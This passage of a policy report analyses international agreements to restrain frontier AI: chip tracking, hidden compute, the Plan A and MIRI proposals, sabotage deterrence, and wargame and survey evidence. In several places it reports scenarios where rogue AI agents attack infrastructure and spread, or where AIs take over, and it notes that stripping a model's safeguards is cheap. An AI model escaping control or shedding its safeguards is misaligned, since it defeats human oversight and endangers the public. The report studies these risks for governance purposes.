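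### Programmes that nobody has declared

Sensors and taps do not help with a data centre that inspectors have never visited. To find one, inspectors would depend heavily on insiders reporting it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If 300 people knew about a secret programme and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 50 people, it would be 39%.

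Real employees would not act independently, because a government could vet them, watch them and threaten them all with the same punishment. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet 16 years passed before a defector exposed it. That is far too slow for AI, where there may be less than a year to respond.

A formal whistleblower programme might work faster. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer had declared, so they could recognise a lie. Employees would meet inspectors regularly and in person, which would make it harder to silence anyone without the inspectors noticing. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could further encourage employees to come forward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, keeping to agreed questions so that nobody had to reveal unrelated secrets.

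Unlike both of these methods, spying does not need a government's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But intelligence is harder to use as proof, because a government may not want to reveal how it got the information, and other countries may suspect it of lying.

As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about a secret project. People would still have to build and maintain its data centre, but many of them would not need to know what it was for.

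*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining all these sources with supply records, power data and inspections of suspicious sites. Each may catch what another misses. For example, a state that hid a data centre underground to avoid satellites would still need builders and engineers, who might reveal it.

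### What a small hidden share could do

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, estimates that inspectors could track 98.5% of AI chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days at 40% of its top speed. The table compares the hidden 1.5% with the training of Grok 4 in 2025, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely disclose such figures, and runs in 2026 may have been larger.

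| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Hidden 1.5% | Operations in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | One-fifth |
| United States | About 12 million | 180,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 times |
| World | About 20 million | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | Twice |

The American figure assumes that the United States has three-quarters of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. On these numbers, hiding the same percentage of chips is much more dangerous in the country that has more of them. A hidden American fleet could repeat a 2025 frontier run in less than 100 days, while a Chinese one would need more than a year. China could still train a model with about 25 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

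The 30,000 Chinese chips would need about 30 to 40 megawatts. Analysts could probably find them from satellite images if they were all at one site. If the chips were split evenly among ten sites, each site would use three or four megawatts, well below the level at which Clymer's program worked.

A tracking rate of 98.5% would also be hard to reach. Smuggled chips alone may make up about a third of China's compute, so inspectors could reach that rate only if Beijing declared most of them. But 30,000 hidden chips would be only about 0.25% of American compute. In Gan's main example, a follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute needs 12 months to catch up. The hidden Chinese chips would therefore probably take longer than that, unless their number grew or China's researchers found better methods.

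### Why checking gets harder

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable AI with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years and about 3,000 in five. By then, satellites might not be able to detect it. Countries could lower an agreement's compute limit, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

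A high limit on the computation used in training is much easier to check than a low one, but it leaves a smaller margin of safety. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which about 290 H100s could perform in 100 days. That many chips would fit in a few shipping containers. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take about 290,000 H100s over the same period.

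Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would slow the problem, but inspectors would have to enforce it mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely. They see checks as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences.

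Training spread over many sites creates a similar difficulty. Frontier developers have mostly used closely connected chips, because chips in different places take longer to exchange results. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that scattered training will become almost as efficient. A state could then divide a secret run among sites too small for satellites to identify. Records that track each chip from the factory would still work, at least for chips made after the agreement began.

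Some of the most recent gains in AI come from letting a model work longer on a problem before answering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules. Reinforcement learning already blurs it, because the model spends much of its training producing answers for a grader. A power sensor that flagged only training could miss some reinforcement learning, and it would miss a permitted model doing AI research. Recomputation and network taps would still help, because they can check what a data centre did without relying on that distinction.

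### How ready the methods are

Two reviews from July 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues, share an author, Miles Brundage. Both conclude that countries could eventually check compliance with rules on large data centres, but they differ on how soon and by which methods.

Harack and colleagues say inspectors could not check such rules today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take years. Baker and colleagues give no such timetable. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems, and they note that close monitoring could require millions of sensors or network taps.

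The tests from 2026 support the more cautious view. Researchers have tried current probes on single chips, tested a building meter only in simulation and designed a network device that still needs a hardware trial. But Harack and colleagues' estimate depended on a focused effort, and nobody has made one. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024 and another $2–10 million announced for related work in 2025, far less than companies spend on data centres. More research funding could also make agreements last longer by lowering the cost of monitoring. In Gan's main example, halving that cost extends cooperation by about a year.

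The reviews also disagree about which methods governments could use first. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could be introduced quickly, because some leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues think attackers could break the current versions, and consider whistleblowers and interviews the most readily available methods. Harack and colleagues agree that these would be quick to set up, but would not let an agreement depend on them alone. The Soviet programme stayed secret for a long time, which supports their caution.

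### Protecting secrets

Any check that reassures one country may expose something the other wants to protect. For AI companies, the most valuable secrets are their models, code and data. Harack and colleagues propose that the rival countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. It would run the inspectors' tests on a company's data and release only the results, so neither government would see the data. Baker and colleagues propose similar trusted computers, but pay more attention to the risks of the monitoring equipment. A network tap could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so they would have both sides inspect the designs and take random devices apart.

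A sensor that works as intended can still reveal too much about a model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's structure and parameters. Their probe took ten million readings a second, but their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 of that detail, so inspectors could agree to record less. A building meter that takes two readings a second would probably reveal much less about a model.

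Military secrets are harder to protect. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover computers that armies and intelligence agencies use, and they design their system to keep the work on those computers private. Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing where data centres are, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. But an inspector at a military data centre could see much more than its location. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive military equipment, which governments could start doing before they agree on anything else.

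## Proposals for reaching developers outside an agreement

Inspectors can enter a data centre only where a government lets them in. To reach developers elsewhere, members of an agreement can try to persuade those developers' governments to join, or they can withhold chips from the developers or attack their data centres. A government that joins can make its companies follow the rules, including by testing their models and opening their records. Withholding chips or attacking data centres may leave a developer with less hardware, but the developer can still use the rest as it likes.

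Five proposals combine these methods differently. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scher and colleagues wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. The others are deterrence by sabotage, a club of chip buyers, and Finke's agreement between the NATO countries and China.

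| Design | Parties | Rule | Reason to join | Penalty | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | United States and China, then others | Audited data centres and a shared ceiling on capability | A draw for China; access and wealth for others | Rivals destroy the cheat's data centres | A government would do this and lose its own |
| MIRI draft | United States and China in charge, open to all | No large training runs, and limits on research | Only members may own large groups of chips | Sanctions, then force | Both governments come to fear extinction |
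| Sabotage | None | No state may try to dominate through AI | None needed | Cyberattacks, then military strikes | Rivals recognise the attempt in time |
| Chip club | United States and chosen partners | Conditions on the use and security of chips | Chips, models and markets | Loss of supply | Outsiders have no other supplier |
| Finke's agreement | NATO countries and China | Cap on training compute | Freedom to leave | Mainly loss of reputation | Members notice an outsider catching up |

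### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a story that runs to 2040, and describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story, outlines the deal. The United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can visit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train models there, under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. The companies must also publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

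Other countries join later and have little say. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems create. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" and says it is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. All the important chip factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them, so the two powers could cut off chips to any country that refused to join.

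That would become less true as the plan went on. By 2040 the rest of the world would hold 45% of the compute in use, up from 12% before the deal, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

#### The missing 1.5%

Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A passage from the plan's supplement on covert projects, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts only a year before the deal and that American officials carry out the plan competently. A programme that started earlier might hide more.

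The supplement's median estimate is 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of the compute China had at the end of 2025. The percentage is small only because the world would have many more chips by then. Running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, the hidden chips could perform about ten times the computation used to train Grok 4. The AI Futures Project still expects a hidden programme to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the legal projects would have far more compute. Gan's test of Plan A, which gives a follower 12 months to catch up, is much less reassuring.

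#### If the deal collapses

Plan A slows research on algorithms but lets the number of chips grow. Forethought argues that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could therefore be faster than the one it had stopped. In the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the build-up would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

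More developers would also be competing, because companies in many countries would own enough chips and have read the published algorithms, including those the agreement had banned. Any of them could start using the banned methods at once.

The main proposal is for the United States and China each to be able to destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission.

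Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it could deter the victim from enforcing the deal, because the victim would lose its own data centres in return. China would have an extra reason to hold back. It would have more than half as much working compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost their data centres and had to use the older chips they kept in storage.

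The threat also works less well when there is a third power. If Europe developed frontier AI, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones it could not reach.

*Additional research for Plan A* accepts part of this criticism, saying that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would address it and be easier to enforce. The plan limits algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. In a reply to another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors also defended having many developers, arguing that companies and governments would find it harder to abuse AI if more companies in more countries had it. That may be true while the deal lasts, but it does not make a race among those companies safer.

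#### Whether China would sign

Alexander expects China to accept a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from a draw. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that China leads in areas such as batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe it is losing. The author who responded conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but added that the United States would be more eager for a deal if China caught up. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, discusses the view that China would accept equality but not a permanent American lead. If that is right, he thinks there may be no terms both countries would accept.

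*Total research transparency would be nice* favours openness but says that publishing all research would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead.

The plan also has no fixed procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn while in use. Chinese regulators approve of it, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. The plan's author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and that he would welcome a better one.

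In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Because much Chinese progress follows American progress, he expects slower American research to slow China too. That would affect Chinese developers without their consent, but only while they depended on American ideas.

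### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose stopping progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Unlike in Plan A, they therefore treat other countries as a serious problem from the start of their draft.

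The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in person. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals. A group of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

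Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Past trends suggest that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 16 chips could do in a week what would take them two years today. The draft therefore also bans research into better AI chips, and research that makes training much more efficient or lets developers spread it over unmonitored sites.

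Plan A requires developers to publish much of the research that MIRI's draft would ban. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to keep such research secret instead, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Secrecy would keep any very efficient method from most outsiders, but it would make cheating easier for the two most powerful members. As another commenter pointed out, both governments would know about the method and could use it in secret.

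#### Pressure on non-members

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell non-members ordinary processors with features of 28 nanometres or smaller, such as those in phones and laptops. Few countries could tolerate these restrictions for long. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the draft allows for a ban on that too.

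If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually use force, which the draft justifies as self-defence under the UN Charter. This is much harsher than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they cannot accept even a few exceptions.

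The rules are weaker against the two countries in charge. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which under the draft are expected to keep watch independently.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to accept the draft. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. The danger to outsiders is that the United States and China might adopt the restrictions on everyone else before agreeing to effective checks on themselves.

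### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival about to dominate it through AI would sabotage the rival's project. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

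Sabotage could start as covert tampering with a training run and escalate to cyberattacks on power plants or missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say this threat already exists because large data centres are easy to find and damage. To make this deterrent more stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and that companies build data centres far from cities.

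Sabotage could in principle reach any developer with a large data centre, whether or not anyone has signed an agreement. But it would be safer to use against a weak country than against China or Russia, which could respond with nuclear weapons.

*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the proposal unrealistic and warns that the race already gives states more reason to strike a rival's AI infrastructure first. It proposes making AI systems harder to disable instead. That might reduce the temptation to strike, but it would also weaken the deterrent, which relies on data centres being vulnerable.

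Sabotage also requires a government to recognise a bid for dominance before it succeeds. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a warning about AI would probably come from experts who disagree with one another, an objection that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes to Plan A's threat. A large training run might produce a better chatbot or a decisive military advantage, and even its developer may not know which until the run is over. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over an ordinary product if it acted early.

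Sabotage and military strikes have often only delayed nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into a secret programme. An AI developer could recover even faster from the destruction of a data centre if it had a copy of its model elsewhere.

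### Clubs

A club gives its members something valuable and denies it to everyone else. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created one for chips. Eighteen close American allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China could not have bought any. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how the rule pressed countries in the middle group that hoped to become AI hubs to adopt American standards. To get a special licence, a cloud company had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in its data centres. A similar licence could require a developer to test its models.

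It is hard to keep chips inside such a club. American companies cannot build all the data centres they need at home, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that each new data centre abroad creates another opportunity to divert chips. Companies also tend to build where power is cheap and permits are quick, even if their government would prefer them to build elsewhere.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule and then agreed to sell huge numbers of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to ChinaTalk's *About that AI Middle East deal*. If countries can get chips through separate deals, they have less reason to accept a club's common rules.

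A club might still offer its members faster delivery of chips. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as a moderate tariff on its servers. India would rise from fifth to second in its ranking of places to build data centres if it could finish them a year sooner. Members would therefore gain a lot from faster delivery, and making outsiders wait a year would penalise them seriously.

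Barrett's trade penalty depends on outsiders having nowhere else to buy, but the countries left out can form clubs of their own. China's World AI Cooperation Organization already includes Brazil and Indonesia, which the American rule of November 2026 brought under chip licensing. If Chinese factories could supply chips to such countries, an American threat to withhold them would matter less, and two rival groups might follow different safety rules.

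*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China build frontier AI together. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members would depend less on the two leading countries and have more influence over the rules. Their project would also add a frontier developer not bound by any agreement between Washington and Beijing, though negotiating with one joint project would be easier than with several national ones.

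### When members should be free to leave

A government may refuse to join an agreement that it cannot leave. Finke thinks this matters especially for AI, because governments may change their minds about its risks and benefits more quickly than in other fields. A government that wants to leave but has no legal way to do so might cheat instead. But members have less reason to restrain themselves if they expect the others to leave soon.

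Finke proposes a first term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap on training compute. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end the agreement. A member could leave early only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

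If the cap had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last year preparing for a rush. Conditions based on safety would avoid this but would be harder to judge, and people could manipulate them. For example, if the cap could rise only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. If the members first had to create a joint AI project with a particular country, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing to take part.

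Members might be able to leave a treaty even if it had no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a country withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But this rule applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had discussed outsiders would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this one. An explicit exit clause would avoid a dispute over what they had foreseen.

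MIRI's draft limits what a country could keep if it left the agreement. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even to a member, because a factory could keep supplying a country with chips for years after the country withdrew. The two countries could also cap the number of chips that members make each year.

Under Plan A, a breakdown of the deal would do far more damage, because each country could destroy the other's data centres. That might keep the two countries in the deal, but it also makes joining more frightening. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips, and an American president who foresaw this would have good reason not to sign.

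### Which outsiders each design reaches

The four kinds of outsider respond to very different methods:

| Design | Rival power's laboratories | Company in a third country | Secret programme in a member state | User of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Consent, if China joins | Chip supply, later consent | Audits and the threat of destruction | Only through limits on new releases |
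| MIRI draft | Consent, if China joins | Chip supply, sanctions, then force | Inspections and intelligence | Only for large changes to a model |
| Sabotage | Force, at the risk of war | Force | Force, if a rival finds it | No |
| Chip club without China | Chip supply, in part | Consent or chip supply | Only if members accept inspections | No |
| Finke's agreement | Consent, if China joins | Pressure to join | Depends on inspections | No |

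Companies in third countries are the easiest to reach, because they need chips and their governments have something to gain by joining. Chinese laboratories are the hardest to reach without Beijing's consent. Plan A, MIRI's draft and Finke's agreement all assume that consent, so they show how to run an agreement with China but not what to do if Beijing refuses. The United States could then fall back on sabotage or on chip controls, which have slowed Chinese developers but have not made them accept a safety rule.

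All of the designs rely on inspectors, informants and spies to find a secret programme, so a harsher penalty helps only if the chance of discovery is high enough.

An agreement can do little to control open-weight models once developers have released them. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that already exceeded their proposed limit in mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Their proposal would ban anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to retrain an old model. Sixteen H100 chips would need about 73 days to perform that many operations, but removing a model's safeguards usually takes far fewer. Plan A would stop new releases of advanced open-weight models, though one of its authors says the plan would still work reasonably well without that ban.

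Both designs that give the United States and China the lead would leave other governments little say. MIRI's draft lets the council invite other countries to its discussions, but they get no vote unless the council admits them as full members. Pakistan has already warned against safety rules that deny countries technology. Both designs partly meet that objection, because a country can get access to chips or AI by accepting the rules. But a country that cannot help write those rules has more reason to join a rival bloc or develop AI jointly with other countries, and the two leading powers would then have another frontier developer to win over.

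## Expert polls and simulation exercises

No government has tried any of these designs, so nobody can observe how the United States and China would respond to one. Researchers have instead asked experienced people what they expect, run them through simulated crises, and published estimates of the odds. This evidence is more useful for understanding what someone would have to believe to want a deal than for predicting whether a deal will happen.

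### What former negotiators expect

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, published a poll of 13 experts. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six take part in unofficial "Track II" dialogues on AI safety, where experts from different countries meet without representing their governments.

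Each expert rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks could make real progress, and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

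When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics ranked highest: AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and a return to talks on nuclear risk.

The experts gave scores out of five, so "above 50%" probably means above the middle of the scale, not a better-than-even chance of success. Seven people is also a very small group. If their average score for a topic was 3.1, one person changing a 4 to a 2 would lower it to about 2.9.

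All 13 respondents came from Kimmel's professional contacts or from referrals. The former officials had seen talks with China fail, while people who choose to take part in Track II presumably believe that talking helps. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect who chooses each kind of work as much as what they learned from it. None of the 13 spoke for Beijing, so the poll is a guide to what American negotiators might try first but offers little evidence of what China would accept.

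The results fit the negotiating record fairly well. Biden and Xi reached an understanding on nuclear weapons, and Bessent's first aim in 2026 was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But the former officials already knew about the nuclear understanding when they called the topic feasible, so the match on that topic is partly hindsight.

Their other choice, repairing open-source software, is more surprising because Asia Society expects cyberattacks to be a difficult subject. Software repair may be easier to discuss because both countries run the same programs. It would still require trust, since a government that tells a rival about a flaw gives that rival a chance to exploit it before anyone fixes it.

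### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run the largest known series of exercises on this subject. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person.

Each exercise takes two hours. Between 10 and 16 players act as the president's senior security advisers, facing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Halfway through, the players receive news that changes the situation.

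*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible. They regarded the attack as an act of war if China was behind it, and wanted to move forces to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But they wanted China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could not easily do both.

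A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. All four groups then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had set up before the crisis.

The players wanted to cooperate every time, but largely because of how the scenario was set up. They know for certain that an AI is to blame, while a real government might spend weeks arguing about it. Nobody plays China, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would believe the American explanation or answer the call. In 2001 and 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls during much smaller crises.

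The players were also less senior than their roles. By RAND's count, current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places and analysts filled the other 33. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The group with the most officials also wanted cooperation, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on analysts playing the roles.

The exercises strengthen the case for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. But the players also wanted ways to trace an attack quickly, because with a channel alone they would not know whether to believe what they heard.

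#### When China is the competitor

In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China is the rival from the start. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a second *Infinite Potential* report, found that players in six runs of the exercise favored different responses depending on what they thought AGI would bring. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass the government's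 usual procedures to get it.

This agrees closely with the formal models, in which beliefs about danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds, using a mathematical model for RAND, that adding catastrophic risks that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who design models and exercises often share the same ideas about races. Still, it suggests that a government's view of the risk may matter more than the details of a proposed treaty.

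Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are good at revealing missing telephone numbers and plans, but it would be a misuse to count how often players cooperate and treat the result as a probability.

### Games in which China has players

In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, one team plays China, and others play the United States and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. The teams choose policies and develop AI over a series of turns, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

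The game's organizers have reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Weak cybersecurity was another recurring problem, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the technology behind it.

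These findings match the models' predictions about races and enforcement, but they come from facilitators who also helped decide the outcomes. The game is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures, so it will naturally make a careless race look dangerous. Bad outcomes in the game are therefore weak evidence that real races would go badly.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This was a reasonable guess, but the players then had to treat it as a fact. The actual tightening of chip rules in November did not stop Xi from calling for coordination on AI.

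#### The same game with a different government in charge

Two exercises run by the AI Futures Project show how much a single assumption can affect the outcome. In the first, which the humans won easily, the American president was far more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect a real one to be. The United States led an agreement to pause. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

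In the second, China had the competent and worried government, while the American companies and other players behaved as the designers expected. China wanted a pause but could not get one, and the AIs took over. According to one player, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care about the danger.

Two sessions are weak evidence, and the second session's scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. Still, the contrast is consistent with the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, since a laggard has much less to offer in a deal than a leader.

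The exercises also assume that China would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. Kimmel expects nearly the opposite. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel thinks it may treat AI the same way and see a proposed deal as a covert attempt to contain it. Official talks have not settled the matter, since neither government is known to have proposed a limit.

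### Experiments with a shared danger

Laboratory experiments, unlike crisis exercises, can have participants make the same choice many times with real money at stake. Some of the most relevant experiments were designed with climate change in mind.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Each group had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. If a group fell short, its members risked losing everything they had kept. With a 90% risk of loss, five of ten groups reached the target. With a 50% risk, one group did, and with a 10% risk, none did.

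A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. A student in a group that paid nothing would keep €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Cooperation was clearly worthwhile only at the 90% risk, and even then half the groups failed. Believing in a serious danger may be necessary for an AI agreement, but the experiment suggests it would not be enough.

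Scott Barrett, whose treaty model appeared earlier, and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that the kind of uncertainty matters too. Groups nearly always made enough effort to prevent a catastrophe when they knew exactly how much was needed, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they did not know how much effort was needed, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that doing a little less would make no difference.

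Frontier AI resembles the last case, since nobody knows at what capability a model would escape control. Governments could agree on a clear numerical limit, such as a cap on training compute, but a government that doubted the limit could still persuade itself that going slightly over was harmless.

The students in these experiments could save money by contributing less, but there was no prize for finishing first. In the race models, that prize is the main reason developers cut back on safety, so cooperation on AI could be harder than it was in the laboratory.

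### What the public and researchers want

Public opinion could make a deal easier to sign, at least in the United States. But survey answers depend on whether the question mentions a rival.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of such a race, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to one were almost uncorrelated with their answers to the other. A president could therefore find public support for either policy or both.

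Newer surveys show more caution. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and people who support waiting in general may not support it while China continues.

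The Chinese public seems more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos notes that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole. People who like AI products may also want a treaty on the most dangerous models, so the survey is weak evidence of whether either public would support one.

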